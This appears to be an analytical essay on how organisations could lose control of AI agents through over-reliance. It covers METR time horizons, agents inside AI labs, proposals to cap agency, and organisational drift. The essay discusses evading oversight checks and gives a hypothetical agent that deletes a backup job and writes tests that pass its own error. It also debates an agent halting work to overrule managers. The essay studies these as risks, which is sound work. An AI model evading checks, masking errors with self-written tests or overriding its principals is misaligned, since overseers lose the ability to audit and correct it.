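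Adding an AI model to such a program doesn't necessarily turn it into an agent. Suppose dozens of banks buy the same model to estimate the risk of commercial property loans, and their software adjusts lending terms every night based on its estimates. The model produces a number, and the software applies a rule. If the model underestimates the risk for one type of building, all the banks make the same bad loans at once, and the losses could easily exceed a billion dollars. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that institutions that depend on shared models may suffer correlated failures instead of isolated ones. They also note that quite limited systems can be hard to control if people deploy them widely enough or connect them to consequential decisions.

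Chin mentions an existing classification of AI catastrophes with categories for human agency, AI agency, combinations of the two, and no agency. Chin also draws on Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents, which holds that when a system is complex and its parts depend closely on each other, minor failures can interact unexpectedly and cause a disaster, even if each part seems to be working as intended. On this theory, an accident can happen without anything in the system pursuing a goal.

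Even without AI, an organisation can drift into what looks a lot like over-reliance on software. Many large companies have an old program that everyone is afraid to touch because the people who wrote it left years ago. But somebody once understood that program well enough to write it, and it doesn't take on new kinds of work. An AI agent can do a job for which nobody ever wrote out the steps, so the organisation may have no earlier understanding to recover. Agency doesn't create the drift, but it can speed it up and extend it to work that ordinary software could never do.

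### Competence and awareness

The reviewers' own pathway requires competence as well as agency, because the AI gains its freedom through what Barrett and colleagues call a "history of quality work". Agency is therefore not "the only strictly necessary capability" in that pathway.

A more competent agent can have more opportunity to do serious damage, because people stop checking its work. Suppose an agent makes a dangerous mistake in one change out of every 50, at random, and staff carefully check its first 500 changes. They are practically certain to find a mistake and will keep checking. If the rate is instead one in 10,000, the chance that the first 500 changes contain no dangerous mistake is 0.9999^500, or about 95%, so the staff will probably see a perfect record and relax. If the agent then makes 20,000 changes that nobody checks, the chance of at least one dangerous mistake is 1 −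 0.9999^20,000, or about 86%. Real mistakes also tend to cluster in unfamiliar situations, which makes a clean record on familiar work an even poorer guide.

Chin distinguishes hazards of competence, where a model succeeds at something people don't want, from hazards of incompetence, where it fails at something they do want. Over-reliance involves both. The AI has to seem good enough to win people's trust, but still be capable of failing badly after they stop checking its work. A system whose errors are hard to see could earn the same trust with less skill.

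The agent also needs access to something important, such as live servers or the code that trains new models. The organisation provides that access, so the reviewers can reasonably leave it off a list of the AI's own capabilities, but that reason doesn't justify leaving off competence.

Situational awareness is a harder case, because Barrett and colleagues say explicitly that the pathway doesn't require it. But to fix a bug, an agent must find out which files exist, which tools it can use, what its last command did and whether the tests now pass. All of this is situational awareness in the broad sense, and without any of it an agent could hardly get past the first step of a task. Barrett and colleagues come close to saying this elsewhere in their review, when they observe that situational awareness helps AI systems become more agentic and that turning a model into an agent can increase its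 effective awareness.

The claim holds up better for a narrower kind of awareness, which is knowledge of tests and oversight. An agent may have detailed knowledge of a company's code without knowing that a safety team reviews a sample of its work every Friday. Knowing about such checks would help a system evade them, but in the over-reliance pathway it has nothing to evade, because the staff have let the oversight lapse on their own. A model could therefore fail most of DeepMind's awareness tests and still have all the knowledge it needed for its daily work.

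### The claim that survives

The strongest version of the claim that the evidence supports is narrower than the original:

For an organisation to lose control by handing whole jobs to AI systems, the systems must be able to plan and carry out the work, know enough about their surroundings to do it, and do it well enough, or seem to, to keep people's trust. They need not hide anything, have aims their developers did not intend, or know that people are testing or overseeing them.

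The first sentence is hard to dispute because handing over a whole job already implies most of it. The second is more open to dispute. To refute it, a critic would have to show that people lose control of a capable and honest agent's work only if the agent also understands how they are monitoring it.

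## Will future models have agency by design?

Frontier developers are likely to build AI systems that can plan and carry out whole jobs. If they weren't, the over-reliance pathway would matter much less, because organisations can hand whole jobs only to such systems. The reviewers' phrase "all future models" is still too strong if taken literally, because people will keep building models that only translate text or sort images, and some researchers are trying to make very capable AI without agency.

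### Why developers want agents

Barrett and colleagues base their premise on commercial value. For example, suppose a programmer needs four hours to fix a bug, and an AI agent can fix it after she spends 15 minutes explaining it. If she has to watch every step for three hours, she saves only 45 minutes. If she can do something else while the agent works and then spend half an hour checking the result, she saves three and a quarter hours. She could also have several agents working on different bugs at once, which would be impossible if each needed her constant attention.

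Developers train for agency directly. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) observe that the leading companies are focusing on generalist agents, which would plan, act and pursue goals across almost all the tasks that people do. One standard method is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that led to success. To make a broken program pass its tests, for example, the model usually has to read the files, form a plan, try a change and recover when it doesn't work.

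Customers want agents, but not agents with hidden aims, and developers test for scheming and try to prevent it. A safety case that relied on a model's lack of agency would hold only if the developer failed to build the agents it plans to sell.

But the same is partly true of the capabilities DeepMind tested. Barrett and colleagues point out that stealth draws on creativity, structured thinking and planning, which customers also want. Deception and good conversation both require some grasp of what other people know and believe. Developers are therefore improving many of the abilities used in scheming along with agency, while trying to prevent a model's tendency to use them against its overseers. The remaining difference is one of degree, since a company could sell an excellent coding agent that knew nothing about how its overseers monitor it, but not one that was unable to plan or act.

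### The debate over tools and agents

Researchers were debating whether AI had to be agentic long before AI agents were commercially available. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed an alternative he called "tool AI" in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*. His example was Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it but leaves the driving to the user. An agent would do the same calculation and then carry out the plan. Karnofsky thought very powerful AI could work like Google Maps, so that people could review a plan before anyone acted on it.

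The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools would face constant pressure to become agents. He argued that people are slow and expensive, so a trading firm that waits for a person to approve each trade will lose to one that doesn't. He also argued that agency makes a system more intelligent. Deciding which data to collect, which calculation to run or how long to think about a problem is a kind of action, and a system that learns to make these decisions well will learn faster and give better answers. So even a developer who only wanted a better tool would have a reason to build an agent.

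Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned whether general capability requires a single agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described a large collection of AI services that each do a limited task and then stop. Some of the services would develop new ones. He argued that together they could do anything a superintelligent agent could, without any single system pursuing long-term goals of its own. Drexler accepted that people might build such agents anyway, but denied that they needed to.

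The market has mostly developed as Gwern predicted. The difference between tools and agents has also turned out to be small, because the same model can answer questions in a chat window and fix bugs in a coding program. The main difference is that the coding program runs a loop of ordinary software that carries out the model's commands and feeds the results back to it.

Drexler's idea may still describe how agents will handle very large projects. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that people nearly always divide up projects that take years, though they can hardly split a one-hour debugging job. If agents could consistently do tasks of about 80 hours, "manager" agents might divide a project of any size among "workers", and with good records each agent could do its part without understanding the whole. Cotra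 doubts that this will fully work, because people on large projects benefit from a shared sense of the bigger picture, and dividing up a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months.

If a system of models, records and software works even fairly well, a company could give it a year's work without anyone building a single AI that can pursue a goal for a year. The system as a whole would have the agency, and staff could lose track of it at least as easily as they could lose track of a single agent.

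### METR's time horizons

The best-known measure of how much agents can do is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human expert time, at which an agent should succeed with a given reliability. To estimate it, METR's researchers time experts on a set of mostly software tasks, give the same tasks to an AI agent, and fit a curve that relates the agent's success to the experts' time. The curve has this form:

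P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time an expert needs and h is the 50% horizon, since the formula gives one half when t equals h. The number β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. An agent's 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β), so an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of four hours if β is 1, but only one hour if β is 0.5. These horizons are measured in expert time, and the agent itself might finish a 16-hour task in 20 minutes.

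*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that METR's horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best 50% horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

This is much faster than the trend in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February. The Report said that agents could complete software tasks of about half an hour with 80% success, and that the length of these tasks had been doubling roughly every seven months. On that trend, agents would manage projects of several hours by 2027 or 2028 and of several days by 2030. It added that even 80% success was probably too low for autonomous use in many professions. The half-hour figure isn't directly comparable with METR's 27 hours, because the required success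 rates differ. But a horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold in a year, compared with about 10-fold if it doubles every 3.6 months.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single model's horizon. Cotra reports that when METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 early in 2026, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR (2026) found that correcting for noise in the human completion times might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out a reduction anywhere between zero and 60%. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to account for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in those times could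 shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI as the time they take humans rises from about 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. If that is right, METR's chart exaggerates how much models improved while their time horizons were in the easy range, but it doesn't exaggerate their more recent gains in the same way.

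It is harder to tell how far any of this applies to real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compares estimates based on METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google have released about agents inside their own companies. At 80% success, the estimated time horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's for matching models. His figures imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Some of the gap might exist because some of the real tasks were impossible, an objection Naam discusses.

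*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, working without help, finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. Although this looks better than a 12-minute horizon at 80% success, the formula above can roughly produce both figures if β is a little over 0.5, which means success falls slowly as tasks get longer. Such a slow decline would make sense if the kind of task matters more than its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models.

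Agents also do worse where success depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The research organisation Epoch AI gave six leading models some of its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

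These failures don't weaken the reviewers' premise much, because a system can be an agent even if it does its job badly. But they suggest that many jobs aren't ready to be handed over to agents, and that an agent's performance on easily checked work is a poor predictor of its performance on work that requires judgement.

### Agents inside the AI companies

The companies that build agents also use them extensively. Claude wrote more than 90% of the code contributions at Anthropic, its developer, in September 2026, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported on in October. Daily code output per engineer was over 45 times its 2024 level. Engineers there increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line.

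The share of code Claude writes doesn't show who is in charge, because engineers could decide what to build and have the model write all of it. A better measure is Anthropic's estimate, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, with people supervising. Some caution is reasonable because Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and the headline of Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, puts "leads" in quotation marks.

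Outsiders have had only a limited view. METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution probably explained most of the increase. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

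OpenAI describes an arrangement in which people make more of the decisions. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. For now, its staff set the priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

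Keeping people in these roles gets more expensive as agents get faster. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic, which the company calls an example of Amdahl's law. If AI makes a fraction p of the work s times faster, the law gives the speed-up of the whole as:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose writing code used to take 60% of a team's time, and an agent now does it 20 times faster. The team as a whole becomes only about 2.3 times faster, and even an infinitely fast agent could not get it past 2.5, because the other 40% of the work takes as long as before. If the team also halves the time it spends on that 40%, for example by reviewing less, the speed-up rises to about 4.3. Once an agent does most of the production, nearly all of the remaining gains come from cutting the human part. This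 gives managers a reason to loosen oversight even if nobody has decided it is unimportant.

### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues propose a different direction for AI development. Their "Scientist AI" would try to understand the world without trying to change it. It has two main parts, a world model that generates theories to explain the available data and an inference machine that uses the theories to answer questions. Both keep track of how uncertain they are. In the language of probability, the system averages over the theories instead of betting on its favourite:

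P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

For example, suppose one theory has a 70% probability of being true and implies a 99% chance that a drug is safe, while a rival theory has a 30% probability and implies a 50% chance. The system would report about 84%. A system that relied on the leading theory alone would report 99% and be badly overconfident.

An agent learns from the consequences of its actions, whereas a Scientist AI would learn from a fixed objective that doesn't depend on the AI's effects on the world. This objective has a single best solution, which the system should approach as it gets more computing power. To prevent self-fulfilling predictions, such as an election forecast that sways voters, users could ask the AI what would happen if it didn't exist.

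Scientists could use the system to suggest explanations and design experiments. It could also act as a guardrail for ordinary agents. Before an agent ran a command, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of various harms, and the software would block the command if the risk exceeded a limit that people had chosen.

One objection is that anybody could turn a good enough Scientist AI into an agent. A user could ask which action is most likely to achieve a goal, carry it out, report the result and ask again, and a short program could automate these steps. The design might make the model safer to develop, but it doesn't limit what people can build around it. Gwern's argument also applies, since companies with agents may learn faster and sell more. Bengio and colleagues answer part of this by arguing that probabilistic predictions are enough to design good experiments, without a reinforcement-learning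 agent. That could keep a Scientist AI competitive in science, but it wouldn't help a company that wants an AI to handle customer complaints without human direction.

It may also be hard to build. No computer can consider every possible theory of the world, so Bengio and colleagues would use neural networks to approximate the ideal calculation. The guarantees would then be only as good as the approximation. Their paper is a research plan, and Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to pursue it. Meanwhile, commercial developers have moved further towards agents.

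Even a successful Scientist AI might not prevent over-reliance. As a guardrail, it might catch an honest agent's mistake in time to prevent damage, which would be an improvement on a tired reviewer. But staff could stop checking the guardrail too, just as the hypothetical grid operators stopped checking a model that only gave advice.

LawZero also faces the problem of agency that nobody designed. A language model that learns only to continue text may pick up human goals and ways of thinking, because people with goals wrote the text. Bengio and colleagues therefore plan measures to stop agency from emerging in the Scientist AI, including a design that doesn't carry information over from one question to the next. If agency can emerge this way, the reviewers' prediction about future models is more likely to be right, though design is only part of the reason.

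### Proposals to cap agency

Developers could also build agents but limit their agency. Bengio and colleagues list several ways to do this: restrict an AI's knowledge to one field, narrow the range of actions it can take, or limit how far ahead it can plan. A medical-imaging system with no knowledge of computer security would be bad at hacking even if it acquired the wrong goal.

Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* that agency be measured and regulated separately from intelligence. They break agency down into how rigid a system's preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues a goal. They would measure and adjust these properties through patterns of activity inside the model. Regulators could then limit agency in particular fields, insurers could charge more for systems with more agency, and a general limit could guard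 against harm to society.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre worries mainly about systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy (his word for much of what others call agency). He argues that society could have very capable AI with one or two of these properties and should avoid combining all three. Like Karnofsky, he recommends building tools.

A cap on agency would have to apply to the whole system. If it only limited each model's planning horizon, a company could get around it by having many agents with short horizons pass a long project between them, as in Cotra's example of managers and workers. A cap would also remove much of what customers pay for, so a developer that adopted one alone would probably lose business to competitors. Laws could remove that disadvantage within a country, but only if regulators could measure agency well enough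 to enforce them. Limits on an agent's permissions are easier to write down and check, but they don't cap its agency.

### From agency to autonomy

A few companies decide how much agency the leading models have, and an update can increase it for millions of users at once. Each organisation that uses the models decides how much autonomy to give them. An upgrade may turn a bank's chat assistant into an agent, but the bank still decides whether the agent can make payments and who has to approve them.

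These decisions can take years. The 2026 Safety Report notes that coding assistants became widespread among software developers within one to four years of release, while medical AI that matches human diagnosis in research often needs another three to five years for approval, training and integration. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified work and on open-ended work.

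If they are right, agency could be nearly universal in new models long before most hospitals or government offices hand whole jobs to them. Those organisations would have time to work out what people still need to understand and keep checking. But the reviewers' scenarios take place in software development and AI research, where adoption has been fastest and where the company that builds the agent often also decides how much freedom to give it.

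## How could a fully aligned model cause severe harm?

A fully aligned model could cause severe harm by making a mistake at an organisation that can no longer catch or undo it. People there can slowly lose the ability to check the model's work even if its aims remain what its developers intended.

### How trust leads to an unnoticed error

Suppose a company that processes payments for several hundred banks starts using a fully aligned coding agent. In the first year the agent writes tests and documentation, and engineers read every line. They find fewer mistakes than in each other's work, so managers let the agent change the live software, at first with two engineers approving each change and later with one. Reducing review is reasonable because the agent's record is good and engineers could spend the time on other work.

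The number of changes then grows faster than the number of reviewers. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) studies this problem by applying methods from aviation and other hazardous industries to a coding agent inside a generic AI company. It points out that the same policies control the agent's permissions, the review rules and the monitoring alarms, so the same pressures can loosen all three at once. Exceptions to the permission rules pile up. Staff delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything. The review requirements stay the same on paper, but each reviewer has more to read. The same fault may then get through several safeguards that the company believed were independent.

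Reviews also become less independent. The agent submits each change with an explanation, and a reviewer who reads it tends to check whether the code matches the explanation rather than whether the change is a good idea. Carlucci and colleagues note that this can happen even to a careful reviewer with plenty of time. The agent has also written a growing share of the surrounding code and tests, so a gap in its understanding can carry over into the tests that should expose it.

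By the fourth year, the engineers who designed the payment company's storage system have left. A manager asks the agent to cut costs, and it deletes the only backup job that copies the record of which payments have gone through. The agent believes the job duplicates another one and gives that as its reason. It wrote the tests with the same mistaken belief, so they pass, and a reviewer approves the change within a minute. Eight months later, an ordinary hardware failure destroys the live copy, and the company can't work out who has paid whom. Restoring the old code can't recover backups that were never made. Banks freeze accounts, businesses can't pay their staff, and the losses pass a billion dollars.

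The agent hid nothing and did what the payment company wanted as well as it could. The company could have switched it off at any time. But Carlucci and colleagues count control as lost when people can't constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. Nobody knew about the problem during the eight months when the company could have fixed it.

### The same process in AI research

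In Barrett and colleagues' other case, AI takes over much of the research on new AI models. The case follows the same course, but errors may be harder to notice. Customers complain when a payment service stops working, but when a research agent reports that a new training method is safe, there may be no independent result to check that against.

Suppose an aligned research agent builds a filter to remove examples of deceptive behaviour from training data. The agent misreads the labels in one large data source, so the filter lets everything from that source through. It makes the same error when it writes the filter's test, so the test passes. The researchers stopped reading this part of the code a year ago, so they miss the error and train their next model on the data. The new model picks up a tendency to deceive and then takes over the agent's job.

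In this example, an aligned model helped produce a misaligned one. One could fairly object that the successor causes any harm that follows, so the example doesn't show an aligned model causing severe harm. The objection doesn't apply to the payment company example, which involves no misaligned model. But the research example fits how Barrett and colleagues mostly use the over-reliance pathway, as a way for today's models to weaken the defences people will need against later ones. They also warn of a circular dependence. If AI systems help write the monitors, tests and logs that people use to oversee AI, a flaw in the systems can become a flaw in the oversight.

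Replacing a model creates a further problem. Carlucci and colleagues observe that behavior can change overnight while the monitoring is still set up for the old model. Staff may also give the new model the trust that the old one earned.

When many agents work together, harm may not trace back to a particular mistake. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2026 framework for organisations that use agents, describes how agents' shared vocabulary and conventions can drift away from reality as the agents adapt to each other. For example, a group of research agents might keep using a score to measure safety long after it stopped tracking safety, although no agent decided to change its meaning.

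Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and have not confirmed that any of the patterns they describe occur in practice. Their analysis develops an idea from the review by Barrett and colleagues, but it is not independent support for that idea because Fillingham and Walpole worked on both. Older industries provide better evidence that organisations drift in this way.

### Why competent organisations drift

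The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen offered an influential explanation in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He pictured an organisation moving within a space that has three boundaries. It goes bankrupt if it crosses the first, overloads its staff if it crosses the second, and has accidents if it crosses the third. Managers push it away from bankruptcy by demanding efficiency, and staff push it away from overload by finding easier ways to work. Both pressures tend to move it towards the accident boundary, while safety campaigns push it back. People can easily notice costs and workloads every day, but they may not know where the accident boundary is until they cross it.

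An AI agent can strengthen both pressures, because skipping a review saves the company money and saves the reviewer effort.

Rasmussen's main example was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. It had left harbour with its bow doors open, but Rasmussen traced the accident to many earlier decisions about the ship's design, its loading, the number of passengers, the berths and the timetable. People in different departments had each tried to save money or time. None could see how far the others had reduced the margin of safety, and in the end a single human act was enough to cause the disaster.

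He also explained why investigators so often blame such accidents on human error. Hardly anyone follows every rule exactly, which is why civil servants can go on strike by doing so. After an accident, investigators can therefore nearly always find somebody who broke a rule. At the payment company they would find the reviewer who took no more than a minute to approve the change, even though all the reviewers had been working that way for years.

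*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* turned this theory into a computer simulation, which reproduced the drift Rasmussen described. This shows that the theory is coherent, but not how often real organisations drift, because the modellers built the pressures in his theory into the simulation.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how drift looks to the people involved. She calls it the "normalization of deviance", which Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains as a process in which departures from safety rules become ingrained in an organisation. Vaughan developed the idea by studying the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights. They recorded the damage openly, but it seemed more acceptable each time a shuttle returned. The night before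 the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued that the weather was too cold for the seals. Managers overruled them, and *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

According to *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham et al., 2026), NASA by then no longer required proof that a launch was safe, and instead expected those who wanted to stop one to show that it was unsafe. The managers sincerely believed that the shuttle would be fine, so they weren't knowingly risking lives to meet a schedule. In 2003, NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, and the investigators' findings were similar to those on *Challenger*, so an organisation can evidently study this pattern closely and still repeat it.

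Barkett and colleagues credit the safety researcher Sidney Dekker with showing how drift builds up, as each small adaptation makes the next easier to justify. They describe Boeing's 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019. The software that pushed the plane's nose down began as a minor system for rare situations. Boeing gave it more authority and let it rely on a single sensor, and each change was judged acceptable. An AI agent's permissions could easily grow in the same way.

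Barkett and colleagues argue that the leading AI companies face the same conditions: pressure to release products, false reassurance from past success, information that doesn't reach decision-makers, and weak independent oversight. They cite a review of 33 studies that found these conditions in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. This is good evidence that drift is common, but much weaker evidence about how often drift ends in disaster, because they chose their cases from the most thoroughly investigated failures, and organisations that drift and then correct themselves rarely face a public inquiry.

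Drift is also hard to recognise while it's happening. An AI company that relaxes a rule may be getting careless, or it may have learned that the rule was unnecessary. Barkett and colleagues suggest checking what prompts such changes. A change that follows new information about safety would point to learning, while loosening rules under pressure from competitors would point to drift.

### A numerical example

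Some invented figures show how the risk can grow even if the model never gets worse. Let N be the number of changes an organisation makes in a year, p the chance that a change has a severe fault, m the share of those faults that reviewers miss, and r the share of missed faults that the organisation then fails to reverse in time. The expected number of harmful events a year is:

H = N × p × m × r

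Suppose the organisation makes a million changes a year and one in a million is severely faulty. Reviewers miss 10% of the faults, and rollback (restoring an earlier version) fails for 10% of those they miss:

H = 1,000,000 × 0.000001 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

This is one harmful event a century. Now suppose that the organisation makes 40 times as many changes and reviewers miss half of the faults, while the model is exactly as reliable as before:

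H = 40,000,000 × 0.000001 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 2

The organisation can now expect two harmful events a year. The greater volume of changes has multiplied the risk by 40, and weaker review by another five. To return to the old level of risk, the model would have to become 200 times more reliable, making only one severe fault in every 200 million changes.

If a proper review takes 15 minutes, a million changes a year require about 140 full-time reviewers. With 40 million changes, the same people would have about 22 seconds for each, so they could no longer review them properly even if they worked as hard as before.

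The formula is optimistic in treating failures of review and rollback as unrelated. Reviewers are most likely to miss faults in software they don't understand, and their lack of understanding also makes those faults harder to reverse. If rollback failed for half the faults reviewers missed, the expected number would be 10 a year.

A real organisation would be unlikely to tolerate two disasters a year and would presumably tighten its checks after the first. The more dangerous period may come earlier. Suppose the risk has risen tenfold, to 0.1 events a year. If the events are independent, the chance of three years without one is e^(−0.3), or about 74%, compared with about 97% at the original rate. Three clean years are therefore likely at either rate and are weak evidence about whether the looser checks are safe, but such a record tends to persuade managers to loosen the checks further.

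Better models would help, and they may well become 200 times more reliable. But the organisation would get the full benefit only if it kept its checks as they were. Rasmussen found that people often adapted to local safety improvements in ways that cancelled them out, and a more reliable model gives managers a good reason to review less.

### Would ordinary precautions be enough?

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), argues that it is relatively implausible that a mistake could cause severe harm by itself. It distinguishes mistakes from misuse, misalignment and "structural" risks, which arise slowly from the interactions of many people and systems. Its reasoning is that where attackers are a threat, defences strong enough to stop them should also stop accidents, and that elsewhere, testing and other precautions already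 make disastrous human errors very rare. The main exceptions the paper identifies are military systems and scientific research, where an AI might invent a dangerous technology without realising the danger.

Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as severe harm, because losing a billion dollars might not meet DeepMind's standard of significantly harming humanity.

But their argument also depends, as they acknowledge, on people continuing to apply the precautions. When people over-rely on an AI, they gradually stop applying the precautions or hand them over to the AI as well. Over-reliance therefore combines a structural risk, the slow decay of checks, with a mistake that those checks would once have caught. Shah and colleagues say that their categories can overlap, but they leave both mistakes and structural risks outside the scope of their technical plan. They note that people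 have plenty of time, in principle, to counteract structural risks, but the payment company had four years and never had an obvious reason to act.

### Wouldn't an aligned agent warn people?

The strongest objection to the reviewers' claim is that an AI agent, unlike a rubber seal, can report a problem. The developers of an aligned model presumably intend for people to stay in control of it. If the model robustly pursues what they intend, it should notice when people are approving its work in seconds and tell them so. It should point out the changes that most need attention, and perhaps refuse to continue if nobody responds. On this view, a model that quietly lets its overseers lose track of its work isn't fully aligned.

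The objection is partly right, because an aligned agent could slow the drift considerably, for example by keeping good records and explaining unfamiliar parts of the software to new staff. The payment company would have been safer with an agent that volunteered this kind of help. But an agent with good aims may still fail to recognise the danger, and people may not act on its advice.

An agent can't warn anyone about a particular mistake it hasn't recognised. If the reviewer had asked whether the backup job was a duplicate, the agent would honestly have answered yes. It could still warn people generally to check its work more closely. But suppose it correctly estimates that only one in a million of its changes is severely faulty. Managers would probably find that reassuring, even though at 40 million changes a year, reviewers would have 40 severe faults to catch.

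The developers' intentions may also conflict, because they want the agent to be careful but also to work quickly and respect its users' decisions. If the payment company's managers have chosen to review less, an agent that stops work until they hire more reviewers is overruling them on a decision that is theirs to make. Stopping could also cause harm if the software needs an urgent repair. Developers could instruct a model to insist on certain minimum checks, but someone would have to choose those checks in advance.

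Often the agent won't know enough about the organisation. It may see one task at a time and not know how long the reviewer spent on the last one, that someone has deleted a monitoring rule, or that the only two experts on the storage system have resigned. Shah and colleagues give the example of a hospital where staff pass on important information by word of mouth, so an AI with access only to the digital records could make a bad decision. People in large organisations have the same difficulty. According to PSNet (2005), a patient-safety website run by a US government health agency, Vaughan described knowledge at NASA as scattered among separate groups that tended towards secrecy.

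In this pathway, more situational awareness could make an aligned model safer, because the model would be better able to tell people that their oversight was failing.

Finally, staff may ignore a good warning. The booster engineers gave one before the *Challenger* launch, and Barkett and colleagues recount how managers at the US aviation regulator overruled their own engineers' concerns about the 737 MAX. An AI's warnings could be easier still to ignore because there might be so many. An agent that flagged 1% of 40 million changes a year would produce 400,000 warnings. If it flagged far fewer, it would risk leaving out an important one.

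Even someone who takes a warning seriously needs the authority to act on it. Carlucci and colleagues found that AI companies' published safety documents identify who may expand the use of a model before an audit, but not who may cut it back. The companies may have given someone that authority without saying so publicly. If they haven't, a warning could reach many employees without leading to any change.

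These replies don't fully answer the objection. An aligned model would make the pathway less likely, perhaps much less, and the reviewers concede with the phrase "if oversight is inadequate" that an organisation could prevent the harm. But the model can't close the pathway by itself, because people also have to listen to it.

### What "fully aligned" has to mean

Whether a fully aligned model could cause severe harm depends on what alignment means. If it means doing exactly what the instructions say, such a model obviously could, because people can give terrible instructions. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) blames such literal obedience for a sudden stock market crash, in which trading algorithms pursued speed and profit as programmed. But the essay calls these systems misaligned, because it defines alignment as keeping an AI's goals and methods consistent with human values.

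The claim is also true, and more interesting, if "aligned" means robustly pursuing what the developers intend. The payment company's agent meets that standard, since it had the right aim but mistakenly believed that the backup job was a duplicate. Requiring it to pursue the good of humanity instead wouldn't have prevented the mistake, because an agent with that aim could have believed the same thing.

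Shah and colleagues use a stricter test. They call a model's behaviour misaligned if the model knowingly causes harm that its developers didn't intend. They interpret "knowingly" broadly, to cover any cause of the harm that is present in the model or its training and that the model could in principle predict, even if it can't put that cause into words. A mistake depends on something outside the model. Their example is an AI that jokes about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral.

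By this test, the agent made a mistake if nothing it had seen showed what the backup job was for. If a file it had read explained this, but flawed training had taught it to disregard such files, its behaviour might count as misaligned. The claim is still true, but it covers fewer accidents.

The claim that a fully aligned model could cause severe harm is false by definition only if "fully aligned" means that the model never causes harm people would object to, or that it has perfect knowledge and judgement as well as good aims. People can define the term that way, but both definitions make alignment depend on more than the model. An agent that made the same change at two companies would count as aligned only at the one whose staff noticed the missing backup. Nobody could establish that a model was fully aligned without inspecting every organisation that used it.

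## How well do people oversee AI agents?

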